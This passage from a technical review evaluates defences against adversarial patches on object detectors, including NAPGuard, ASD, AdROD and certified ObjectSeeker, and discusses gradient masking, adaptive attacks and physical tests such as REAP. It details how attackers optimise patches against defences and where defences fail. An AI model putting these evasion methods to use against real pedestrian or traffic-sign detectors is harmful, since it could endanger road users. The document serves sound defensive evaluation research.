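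In the benchmark, most defences raised AP only slightly against these two attacks, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the patches evade the defences. However, the undefended detectors already had an AP above 70, which left little room for improvement. It is fairer to compare the share of the lost AP that each defence recovers, with the loss measured from the mean of 92.70 on clean images. These shares, calculated from the published averages, are approximate because the benchmark's undefended scores don't fully agree with one another.

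| | T-SEA | AdvPatch | TC-EGA | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP without a defence | 36.57 | 33.89 | 44.41 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
| Recovered by PAD | 66% | 59% | 59% | 50% | 62% |
| Recovered by NutNet | 56% | 65% | 74% | 37% | 47% |
| Recovered by NAPGuard | 76% | 69% | 49% | 40% | 13% |
| Recovered by Ad-YOLO | 35% | 40% | 41% | 10% | 4% |
| Recovered by SAC | 22% | 31% | 30% | 0% | 1% |
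| Recovered by DIFFender | 20% | 30% | 32% | −31% | 4% |

PAD recovers almost as much of the loss against naturalistic patches as against the others, so its gains are small mainly because the naturalistic attacks are weak. NutNet recovers a smaller share partly because it also lowers scores on clean images. That drop averages about three points, which is 17% of the loss from GNAP patches but only 6% of the loss from T-SEA. SAC and Ad-YOLO recover almost nothing. The failures that need explaining are those of the three defences that learned to recognise patches from examples, all of which do worse against naturalistic patches.

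Naturalistic patches aren't always weak. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a GNAP patch of a dog reduced the AP of YOLOv5 to 35.11, while AdvPatch reduced it to 49.65. But the dog patch was larger, because they scaled naturalistic patches by 0.2 and most others by 0.15, which gives the naturalistic ones about 1.8 times the area.

### High frequencies or unfamiliar data?

Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the patches' frequencies. They assume, based on earlier research on adversarial images, that the harm lies mainly in the high frequencies. They plotted the frequencies of clean images and of images with AdvPatch and GNAP patches, and found that the high frequencies of the GNAP images resembled those of the clean images. They concluded that a naturalistic patch blends into its surroundings at the frequencies where a patch detector should look for it.

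NAPGuard's training method pairs each image with a sharpened copy. With the same training images, adding this step raised the average precision for locating DM-NAP patches from 54.48 to 98.59.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the frequency measurement with five attacks and found little difference between naturalistic patches and others at high frequencies. They propose instead that defences fail on patches that differ statistically from those they learned from. To measure such differences, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes two sets of images through a neural network, summarises the resulting features of each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and calculates:

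FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0, and a larger FID means the sets are less similar.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced DM-NAP, had already suggested that SAC missed DM-NAP patches because it had trained on noise-like patches with a very different distribution.

### Testing the two explanations

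The makeup of NAPGuard's training data allows a rough test of the distribution theory. The GAP dataset contains patches from eight attacks, but Wu and colleagues put only seven of its 25 patches in the training half: five from T-SEA and two GNAP dogs. About 92% of the training images show a T-SEA patch. If the theory is right, NAPGuard should do worse on patches that are further from T-SEA. The FIDs from T-SEA, which Zheng and colleagues give for three detectors, are:

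| Patches made for | AdvPatch | TC-EGA | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 57 | 75 | 149 | 155 |
| DDETR | 61 | 97 | 119 | 107 |
| YOLOv2 | 63 | 163 | 90 | 184 |

On average, AdvPatch is closest to T-SEA, followed by TC-EGA and then the two naturalistic attacks. NAPGuard's masks follow nearly the same order, overlapping best with T-SEA patches (77.18), then AdvPatch (65.18), TC-EGA (49.23), DM-NAP (35.01) and GNAP (10.59).

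In the YOLOv2 row, the TC-EGA patch doesn't look natural but is far from T-SEA, and NAPGuard reached an AP of only 47.48 against it. On the same detector, NAPGuard scored 68.44 against AdvPatch and 55.92 against DM-NAP. An unusual patch can therefore get past the defence without looking like an ordinary picture, as the distribution theory predicts. The GNAP patch in the same row is not unusual by this measure, so naturalistic patches don't always form a group of their own.

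The theory also doesn't easily explain why NAPGuard, which had trained on two GNAP dogs, located the benchmark's GNAP dogs worst of all. *Diffusion to Confusion* fine-tuned SAC on 10,000 images with diffusion-made patches, but SAC became only slightly better at stopping them, which is further evidence against a simple version of the theory.

The evidence for the frequency theory has problems too. In GAP, Wu and colleagues resized the images with naturalistic patches to 416 × 416 pixels but padded the others with a border. Resizing an image changes its fine detail, so some of the difference in their frequency plot may come from how they prepared the images.

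The training experiment doesn't show which explanation is right either. Adding the sharpened copies to the training data, without the step that aligns their features, raised the score on DM-NAP patches to 91.14. Sharpened copies emphasise high frequencies, but they also make the training data more varied, which should help if the distribution theory is right. The method also improved localisation of AdvCloak patches, which aren't naturalistic, by 31 points, compared with 20 for GNAP.

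The two theories are compatible, because FID measures how much two sets of images differ but not in what respect, and the difference could be in their high frequencies. The results favour the distribution theory as a broad description, mostly because of the TC-EGA exception. A sharper test would be to swap the high frequencies of a naturalistic patch and a noise-like one, and check which hybrid the defence misses.

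### Retraining on more varied patches

Zheng and colleagues tested their explanation by retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the benchmark's training images. They report that this raised AP by an average of 15.09 points across 21 combinations of defence and attack. A few large gains raise that average, and the median gain is 7.98 points. AP for SAC against AdvCloak rose from 4.17 to 71.29, and without that case the average gain is 12.5 points.

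Five of the seven attacks also appeared in the training data, while AdvCloak and AdvTshirt did not. The familiar attacks were very familiar, because the defences saw the same patches in training and only the photographs were new. (The training half holds 56,400 images at 1,000 per patch, so the split can't have kept whole patches apart.)

| | Familiar attacks: before | After | Unseen attacks: before | After |
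|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 | 73.9 | 19.2 | 67.9 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 | 74.2 | 13.2 | 29.9 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| Average | 68.3 | 77.9 | 27.9 | 56.6 |

Training on more varied data raised scores by an average of 28.7 points on unseen attacks and 9.6 points on familiar ones. Scores on unseen attacks started much lower, however, and remained 21 points behind. Ad-YOLO barely improved against AdvCloak, from 18.29 to 22.36.

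NAPGuard's results are the best evidence for the distribution theory. Before retraining, its AP ranged from 68.51 to 83.61 across the five familiar attacks. Afterwards, it ranged from 85.10 to 86.31, and the naturalistic patches were no harder than the rest. These similar scores suggest that NAPGuard now finds nearly all the patches, and that the remaining loss comes from blacking out parts of people.

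It is less clear that the benchmark's variety caused the gains. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the defences on older datasets. Retraining SAC on GAP, which has about a quarter as many patches as the new dataset, raised its AP against AdvCloak to 63.19, a gain 88% as large as the new dataset's. Against AdvTshirt, the gain was only 36% as large. Retraining on APRICOT, whose patches make detectors report false objects, lowered NAPGuard's scores against both attacks by about nine points.

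### A defence for both patches and clothes

Both theories so far concern defences that recognise patches from examples. Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which Zhang, Chang and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for strong contrast at several scales instead. Their measurements showed that AdvPatch and AdvTexture patterns have more contrast than ordinary parts of photographs at five of the six scales they examined, so the difference isn't limited to the finest detail. They didn't measure naturalistic patches. ASD works as follows:

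1. It converts the image to greyscale and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. In each block, it calculates how much the brightness changes horizontally, vertically and diagonally.
2. It replaces each block with a single value proportional to its average and repeats the calculation on the smaller image. Three rounds cover contrasts over 2, 4 and 8 pixels.
3. Wherever the contrast at any scale exceeds a threshold, it blurs the original image.
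4. It runs the detector on the unaltered image and on three versions blurred using one, two or three scales, then merges the boxes.

The last step prevents ASD from missing a small person whose outline it has misclassified as an adversarial pattern. But the merging can also keep a false person detected in the unaltered image, so ASD seems unsuited to defending against appearing attacks.

An attacker can avoid the mask by using a low-contrast pattern, so Zhang, Chang and colleagues combine ASD with a detector adversarially trained on faint noise. They argue that any pattern with low contrast at these scales must be a faint change to the image, which such a detector can resist. Their proof shows only the converse, that changing each pixel by at most ε keeps the contrast at scale i below 2^i × ε. A shirt dyed a single bright colour has no contrast inside it, even though every pixel has changed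 a great deal. Tests therefore have to show whether the combination works.

The table shows AP on Faster R-CNN, with each pattern optimised against the defence it was tested against. AdvTshirt covers more of the person than AdvPatch, and the last two attacks cover all the clothes.

| Defence | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
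| NAPGuard | 96.10 | 47.00 | 10.86 | 2.17 | 0.43 |
| ASD | 96.34 | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| NAPGuard and adversarial training | 96.07 | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| ASD and adversarial training | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

ASD alone does poorly against adversarial clothes, and adversarial training alone does poorly against AdvTshirt. Together they average 68.69 over the four attacks, nearly 22 points more than the next-best combination. Their lowest score is against AdvCaT, which uses only a few camouflage colours and so has less contrast for ASD to detect.

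The advantage is smaller on YOLOv8. The paper's table shows a lead of 4.67 points over adversarial training with LGS, which averages 53.14, and LGS does better than ASD against AdvCaT. The 10.15-point lead reported in the paper's text is over adversarial training alone.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues also tested the combination on five ready-made naturalistic patches, and AP ranged from 89.62 to 92.67. They give no scores for these patches without ASD, so the results could be due more to weak patches or adversarial training than to ASD.

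The ASD paper doesn't compare ASD with PBCAT, the most obvious defence to compare it with, but PBCAT's tests on Faster R-CNN used three of the same attacks and had almost identical undefended scores. ASD with adversarial training scores about ten points higher than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and two points lower against AdvCaT. ASD also raises the time per image from 23 to 57 milliseconds, whereas PBCAT adds no delay. Since ASD changes only the image and PBCAT changes only the detector, someone could also test the two together.

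## Attackers who know the defence, and defences with guarantees

The attackers who tested ASD and PBCAT knew each defence and optimised their patterns against it. Most scores in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues come from an easier test, in which the attacker knows only the detector.

An attacker who knows only the detector f minimises the patch objective from the first section, whose loss depends on f(A(x, δ, t)), the detector's output on the patched image. The evaluator then puts the defence g in front of the detector and scores f(g(A(x, δ, t))). An adaptive attacker includes g when optimising the patch, so the loss depends on the defended system's output.

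Zheng and colleagues describe their white-box setting as the worst-case threat to the detectors, and say it measures a defence's worst-case performance. The setting is close to a worst case for a detector with no defence. But a patch made for an undefended Faster R-CNN isn't designed to evade NAPGuard, so NAPGuard's high AP on that detector shows only how well it stops attackers who don't take it into account.

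For an adversarially trained detector the two kinds of attack are the same, because the defence is in the detector's weights.

### The benchmark's adaptive tests

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which are not part of their main table. For five defences they repeated the attack from each defence's own paper, and for the others they built new ones. They count ten defences but describe attacks on only nine. The one left out is presumably ObjectSeeker, whose proof already covers adaptive attackers.

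| Defence | Where the attack came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | SAC paper | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | NutNet paper | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | DIFFender paper | Less affected than NutNet |
| Zmask | Zmask paper | Relatively robust |
| Jedi | Jedi paper | Relatively robust |
| Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard | New: the attack's objective includes the defence's output | Affected |
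| LGS | New: the objective favours smooth patches | Bypassed more easily than Zmask and Jedi |
| PAD | New: the patch has to resemble its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences do relatively well if they use complex or random models, or if they detect properties that all patches share. PAD relies on the large Segment Anything Model, which makes it hard for an attacker to get useful gradients. DIFFender adds random noise, which makes a patch harder to optimise. Zmask detects extreme activations and Jedi detects high entropy, and a patch that avoids these properties becomes a weaker attack.

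The adaptive tests in *PBCAT* match only some of these findings. Of the five defences that both studies attacked adaptively, Jedi did best under AdvPatch and LGS worst. But SAC came second, whereas Zheng and colleagues single it out as easy to bypass. Adaptive attacks can differ greatly in how well they exploit what the attacker knows.

### When an attack fails because its gradients are poor

The reasons given for PAD and DIFFender explain why an attacker would struggle to find a patch that works, but they don't establish that no such patch exists. Optimising a patch requires information about how each pixel affects the loss. If the defence removes that information or makes it unreliable, the search can fail even though successful patches exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and an attacker with a better search method may get round it.

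Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use after passing through a very long chain of calculations.

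PAD, with its thresholds and separate segmentation model, seems to fit the first description. DIFFender fits the second and possibly the third.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly by approximating the missing derivatives, averaging over the randomness, or restating the problem to remove the long chain. The two defences that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training, but they were still weak, with accuracies under attack of 47% and 15%.

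By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences, almost all of which had such tests, and circumvented every one without new techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

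This is a reason to be cautious about the five attacks that Zheng and colleagues took from the defence papers. Reusing them makes the results comparable with the originals, but each attack comes from the defence's own designers, who had already reported that their method could handle it. SAC's failure is therefore more informative than the success of Zmask, Jedi or DIFFender.

### The indirect test of PAD

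PAD's result is the least certain, because the attack never used PAD itself. Zheng and colleagues could not compute gradients through the Segment Anything Model, which PAD uses, so they required the patch to be consistent with its surroundings in content and image quality, the two properties that PAD checks. The optimiser had to meet this requirement while also hiding the person. The attack may have failed because PAD is robust, or because the requirement was stricter than PAD's actual test or a poor approximation of it.

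Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence, or a close approximation of it, and adding extra terms to the objective only when necessary. They also recommend trying attacks that need no gradients. Such attacks can take a long time against a defence as slow as PAD. At 30 seconds per image, an attack that ran PAD 150 times on each of 100 images, or 15,000 times in total, would take more than five days on one machine.

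### Does avoiding detection weaken a patch?

The argument for Zmask and Jedi concerns the patches rather than the attacker's search. If a patch works because of its high entropy, an attacker who knows about Jedi has to use a weaker patch to evade it.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. It tests LGS, Jedi and its own defence on stop signs with either an ordinary patch from the SysAdv attack or a smoother version of that patch. Each score is the share of images in which the detector missed the sign, mislabelled it or located it badly.

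| Patch | No defence | LGS | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% | 52.1% | 65.5% |
| Smooth | 37.5% | 41.4% | 48.3% |

Making the patch smooth halved its success against the undefended detector. But neither LGS nor Jedi stopped any more of the smooth attacks, and both made the detector do slightly worse. An attacker facing either defence would still have done better with the ordinary patch. The results support the trade-off that Zheng and colleagues describe, and suggest that it also applies to LGS, which they considered easier to bypass.

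The test is limited because the smooth patch was designed for an undefended detector. An attacker who optimised directly against Jedi could look for the best compromise between smoothness and strength.

### What newer attacks imply for DIFFender

Randomness has become a weaker argument for diffusion-based defences since the benchmark appeared. Most of the evidence concerns purifiers, which try to erase an attack by adding noise to the whole image and then removing the noise with a diffusion model. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attackers have broken DiffPure, the best-known purifier, by following gradients through the entire denoising process. They work through this process in segments because storing every step at once would take too much memory.

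*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also uses complete gradients and finds serious weaknesses in several kinds of random purifier. It treats the defended classifier as an average over the purifier's randomness, so the evaluator must repeat each calculation until the average is stable. With too few repeats, the attacker optimises against a random outcome that differs from the one the defence then produces.

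Such a test takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a purifier with only nine denoising steps took two days on two A100 graphics processors. The purifier's output also varied so much that the classifier sometimes misclassified an image it had previously classified correctly. An evaluator who attacks once and stops early could mistake this variation for robustness or for a successful attack.

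None of these tests included DIFFender. They used classifiers, and the last two papers attacked with faint noise rather than visible patches. DIFFender also repaints only the area it identifies as a patch. The results therefore don't show that DIFFender would fail, but they do show that randomness alone isn't enough reason to expect it to withstand attack.

### Checking whether the attack was strong enough

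Evaluators can look for signs that an attack is underperforming. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the model works better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes to the image still fails sometimes.
- Random guessing finds successful attacks that the optimiser misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

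The third and fifth signs suggest testing patches of increasing size, as in the experiment with feature norm clipping. If a defence appeared to protect people who were completely covered by an optimised pattern, that would be a reason to suspect that the attack was flawed.

A defence can show none of the five signs on this list and still mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which studies defences that inject random noise into a network. They object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

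*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) is an example of more careful reporting. It tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent acts on. The attacker knows the defence, follows gradients through almost all of it and averages over its noise. For two of the purifiers, the paper also reports a longer attack, with up to 180 steps and an additional restart. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for the other, so the original attack had clearly not converged on the second. The check used only 20 pages, and the interval around the 15-point drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points, but it still shows that the second purifier's original score is the less reliable of the two.

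### AdROD: a new set of detectors for every frame

AdROD, a defence for self-driving cars by Wu, Guo and colleagues, relies on randomness. A HyperNetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, turns random noise into small changes to a YOLO detector. It can generate ten slightly different detectors for each camera frame. Each detector also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image in its own order, and has been trained to detect objects in the shuffled image. A patch that fools one detector should therefore be less likely to fool the others.

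One version, AdROD-I, runs all ten detectors on every frame and combines their boxes. It keeps high-confidence boxes and a few low-confidence ones on which the detectors disagree most, because disagreement suggests an attack. This takes about 13 times as long as running the detector alone.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew how the defence worked but not the random noise it would draw for each frame. This assumption is fair because nobody can print a new patch between frames, and Athalye and colleagues also made it for randomised defences. The attacker imitated AdROD with two or ten generated detectors and optimised a stop-sign patch against both these and the original detector. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

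| What the attacker had | No defence, patch made with 2 | No defence, patch made with 10 | AdROD, patch made with 2 | AdROD, patch made with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector and some earlier generated ones | 62.5% | 32.6% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Original detector and the generator | 62.1% | 22.2% | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| All of these | 62.8% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 16.9% |

An attacker who knew only the original detector succeeded 72.8% of the time without a defence and 19.5% of the time against AdROD. When the attacker also knew the defence, the success rate against AdROD rose to at most 25.7%. Wu, Guo and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust.

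The columns for ten detectors give reason to doubt that 25.7% is the real limit. AdROD-I itself uses ten detectors, so imitating it with ten should produce a stronger attack than imitating it with two. But the attack became weaker, even against the undefended detector, which was one of its targets. Wu, Guo and colleagues say this is because it is harder to find one patch that fools more detectors. That may be correct, but it also means the search was not working well. They used the same optimisation protocol throughout, so the results don't show whether a longer or better search would have succeeded.

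The last row is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. An attacker who has everything can ignore the extra information and do at least as well as one who has less, yet the success rate fell from 25.7% to 24.5%. The difference is only about three stop signs in a test set of 256, so chance could explain it.

Wu, Guo and colleagues also tried to attack the rule for keeping faint boxes by penalising disagreement between the generated detectors. They tested six weights for the penalty, and each made the attack less successful against AdROD than no penalty. With large weights, the patch also lost much of its effect on the undefended detector. Trying several weights is good practice, but the extra term may again have interfered with optimising the patch to hide the sign.

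AdROD-II, a version that needs less computation, switches on the generated detectors only after an object the car was tracking disappears abruptly. If a patch hides the sign continuously from the moment the sign comes into view, the car never starts tracking it and the defence may stay off. Wu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the full set of detectors at intervals. They ran adaptive tests only on AdROD-I.

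The comparison with other defences was more lenient, because LGS, SAC, Jedi, ObjectSeeker and the adversarially trained detectors faced only patches made for the undefended detector. The detector trained on patched stop signs let 19.0% of the SysAdv attacks succeed, almost the same as AdROD's 19.5%, but a patch optimised against its new weights might have succeeded much more often.

### Attack, retrain, attack again

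In a single adaptive test, the attacker adapts to the defence only once. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* alternates between attacking and retraining YOLOv10. A first-order patch targets the ordinary detector, and training on that patch produces a first-order detector. A second-order patch then targets the new detector, and the process continues for five rounds of retraining.

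The study compares four versions of this process. Each round adds either one new patch or three, and the detector trains either on the latest patches alone or on all patches so far. For each test, the researchers optimised four patches that were not used in training. They also measured AP with plain grey patches, to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of a person.

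The ordinary detector had an AP of 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey patches. In the simplest version, with one patch per round and no reuse, adversarial patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average across all detectors and patches, and by up to 0.16. Only about half of the people in the test had patches, so the effect on those people was probably larger.

Detectors retrained with three new patches per round became more robust to that round's patches but less robust to those of the round before. Training on all earlier patches largely prevented this forgetting. Later detectors were also more robust on average than earlier ones, but newly optimised patches still reduced AP in every version, and retraining only partly restored it.

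The paper's conclusion that adversarial training alone is not enough is too broad, because its detectors were trained on at most a few finished patches per round. PBCAT, which calculates new adversarial changes throughout training, did well even against a patch made for the finished detector. The paper's results do show that resisting the patches used in training is weak evidence of robustness, and that evaluators need new patches made for the final weights. They can't show whether repeated rounds of attack and retraining would eventually stabilise. Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise, which limited the number of rounds, and different settings might have produced stronger patches.

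### What a certificate proves

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, but no number of failed attacks can rule this out. A certificate avoids this problem by covering all attacks within a stated limit at once.

ObjectSeeker can give a guarantee because an image with the whole patch blacked out is the same whatever the attacker printed. The evaluator can therefore check in advance what the detector finds in that image. Xiang and colleagues use 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, ObjectSeeker makes two masked images, one with each side blacked out, for a total of 120.

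Suppose that the person from the first section fills a box of 100 × 200 pixels in an image of 416 × 416, and that the attacker may use one square patch covering 1% of the image, or about 42 × 42 pixels. The evaluator certifies the person in these steps:

1. Choose one possible position for the patch, such as the person's chest, with its lower edge 82 pixels below the top of the box.
2. Find the masks that cover the entire patch. One of them blacks out everything above a line just below the patch, which leaves the lower 118 pixels of the person visible.
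3. Run the detector on that masked image. Suppose it reports a "person" box around the visible part, with an area of 100 × 118 = 11,800 pixels.
4. Check that this box is good enough to survive the later stage in which ObjectSeeker removes duplicates.
5. Repeat the process for every other position the attacker could choose. The person is certified only if at least one mask works for each position.

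The fourth step is necessary because the attacker can still affect the detector's output on the original image. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of that box. An attacker might therefore try to create a false "person" box in the original image so that ObjectSeeker discards the correct one.

The proof shows that this trick defeats itself. To remove the good box, the false one has to cover more than 0.6 × 11,800 = 7,080 pixels of it. All those pixels lie on the person, so the false box covers more than 35% of the person's box and itself counts as a detection. If the good box extends beyond the person, the evaluator subtracts the part outside. In general, ObjectSeeker guarantees a covered fraction T of the object if:

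(0.6 × area of the good box − its area outside the object) / area of the object > T

If no false box removes the good box, ObjectSeeker merges the good box with similar ones. Merging can only make the box larger, so the guarantee still holds.

A patch in the middle of the same person would leave fewer than 80 pixels visible above or below it. If the detector can't recognise a person from any of the remaining parts, the certificate fails. The proof then can't rule out a successful patch at that position, although one may not exist.

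### How many objects get a certificate

Xiang and colleagues report certified recall, the share of objects that pass this procedure, for patches in three zones. A patch is "far" from an object if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height away, "over" the object if any part of it lies inside the object's box, and "close" otherwise. The table shows their results for the YOLOR detector with a patch covering 1% of the image. They set the threshold so that the detector found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO without an attack.

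| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Over the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The last row matters most for person patches, because attackers wear them. In that row, ObjectSeeker can guarantee detection for fewer than one object in five. These figures use T = 0, which counts an object as detected even if the box covers only a small part of it. Requiring more coverage considerably reduces the result for patches over the object.

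The guarantee covers any shape that fits inside the certified square, such as a circle, but not larger patches. Two patches require pairs of masks, and 120 masks make 7,140 pairs, each of which needs another run of the detector. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that even the version for a single patch took almost 97 times as long as an undefended detector. Xiang and colleagues could reduce the delay to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

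### Certified defences in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard with a limited number of patches per image, all made with the T-SEA attack. These are some of the APs for people on YOLOv3:

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |
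| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | – |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | – |

They conclude that empirical defences such as PAD and NutNet perform better than certified ones. That is correct for this attack. With one patch, NutNet leads ObjectSeeker by 18 points, although ObjectSeeker is slightly ahead of Jedi (68.37) and well ahead of SAC (61.92).

But 69.16 is ObjectSeeker's AP against one particular attack, not a certified score. NutNet's 87.42 is the same kind of score, and neither patch was designed with the defence in mind. The comparison leaves out the guarantee, which is the main reason to choose ObjectSeeker. AP also penalises loose boxes that meet ObjectSeeker's own standard. DetectorGuard only raises an alarm, so Zheng and colleagues must have converted its alarms into detections.

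### A floor and a ceiling

A certificate and a test score limit the worst case from opposite sides. For a given defence, set of images and limit on the patch, the two are related as follows:

certified recall ≤ recall under the worst possible attack ≤ recall under any attack tested

Suppose a defence is tested on 100 people, each with one patch. It has certificates for 18 of them, and it still detects 70 under the best attack anyone has tried. Under the worst possible attack, it would detect between 18 and 70. A better attack could lower the 70, and a better proof could raise the 18. A second defence has no certificates and detects 87 people in the same test. Its worst case is between 0 and 87, so it could be better or worse than the first.

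The published figures can't supply the numbers for this example, because ObjectSeeker's 18.0% is a recall for 20 kinds of object in VOC, while its 69.16 is an AP for people in another set of images. The certified figure also assumes a stronger attacker, who can use a different patch for every object, whereas T-SEA uses one universal patch for each detector.

The limits on the patch have to match too. A patch covering 1% of a 416-pixel image is slightly smaller than the 45-pixel patch that Zhang and colleagues pasted on a person of this size at their lowest setting. Anyone closer to the camera would carry a patch well over the certified limit, and adversarial clothes exceed it by even more.

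A direct comparison would test NutNet and ObjectSeeker on the same images with the same patch limits, attack each one adaptively, and count the people covered by a correctly labelled box. ObjectSeeker's worst-case count would then have a certified lower bound and an upper bound from the attacks. NutNet's would have only the upper bound, which is more informative the harder the attackers tried to lower it.

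## Pasted, simulated and printed patches

ObjectSeeker's guarantee and most of the attacks on other defences concern patches that a program pastes into a finished photograph. A real attacker has to print the pattern, put it in place, and hope the camera captures it at a suitable angle and in suitable light. Researchers use several kinds of test to try to measure how much this difference matters.

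Pasting the patch into a photograph takes the least work. A program scales the patch and copies it over the object, as in the APDE benchmark. The program can also tilt and darken the patch first to fit each photograph, as in *REAP*, which puts patches on traffic signs. Other researchers render the whole scene in 3D. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the driving simulator CARLA, while *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs real places from photographs. Printing the patch and filming it is the most realistic test, but it takes the most work.

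| Test | What is real | What the tester can vary easily | Size of one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | The photograph | The patch, its size and its position | 94,000 images (APDE) |
| Fitted to each photograph | The photograph and, roughly, the patch's angle and lighting | The patch | 14,651 signs (REAP) |
| Simulated | Nothing | Everything, including the weather | 7,200 images per attack (Lian and colleagues) |
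| Reconstructed in 3D | The place, roughly | The camera's position and settings | 2,457 views per scene (Yuan and Zhang) |
| Printed and filmed | Everything | Very little outside a laboratory | 540 frames (Zheng and colleagues) |

### Fitting the patch to each photograph

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, who built *REAP*, labelled 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign they worked out two transformations.

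The geometric transformation reproduces the angle of the sign. A program traces the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it, and marks four reference points, such as its corners. It then compares these points with their positions on a sign seen from straight ahead to calculate the perspective transformation for the patch. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transformation that doesn't reproduce perspective.

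The lighting transformation changes each pixel value of the patch as follows:

new value = α × old value + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 20th and 80th percentiles. On a sign in shade, with percentiles of 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, white parts of the patch drop from 1 to 0.4 and black parts rise from 0 to 0.1, so the patch loses 70% of its contrast.

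To check how realistic their rendered patches were, Hingun and colleagues compared them with real patches, using photographs of 44 pairs of real signs with and without a patch. The perspective transformation placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than shifting and scaling alone.

They then compared two tests. The "synthetic" test imitates common practice by placing one clean picture of each kind of sign on random backgrounds, rotated by up to 15 degrees. The other test uses REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that groups the real signs into 11 classes by shape and size. In both, the attacker had full access to the detector and made one patch, ten inches square, for each class. These are the attack success rates:

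| Detector | Synthetic signs | REAP-S |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The synthetic test overstates the success rate of every attack, but by different amounts. Attacks on synthetic signs succeed at least as often against the adversarially trained YOLOF as against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, whereas on REAP-S they succeed only a third as often against YOLOF. The synthetic test also understates the benefit of adversarial training, which prevents 40% of otherwise successful attacks on Faster R-CNN in that test and 87% on REAP-S.

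The order of the sign classes by ease of attack also changes, so a class that is easy to attack in the synthetic test may be hard to attack on real signs. Lighting is probably a large part of the reason. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, mAP under attack fell by another 17 points for YOLOF and 15 for Faster R-CNN, a much larger effect than the geometric step had. The synthetic test shows every sign at full brightness, so its error for each class depends on how real signs of that class are lit, and on their usual size and angle.

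Strong attacks also create a ceiling effect in synthetic tests. With two 10 × 20 inch patches on each sign, the attack success rates for Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, each with and without adversarial training, all lie between 98.8% and 100%, too close together to rank the four detectors. On REAP-S, the rates for the same detectors range from 53.6% to 86.1%.

### Were the attacks on REAP too weak?

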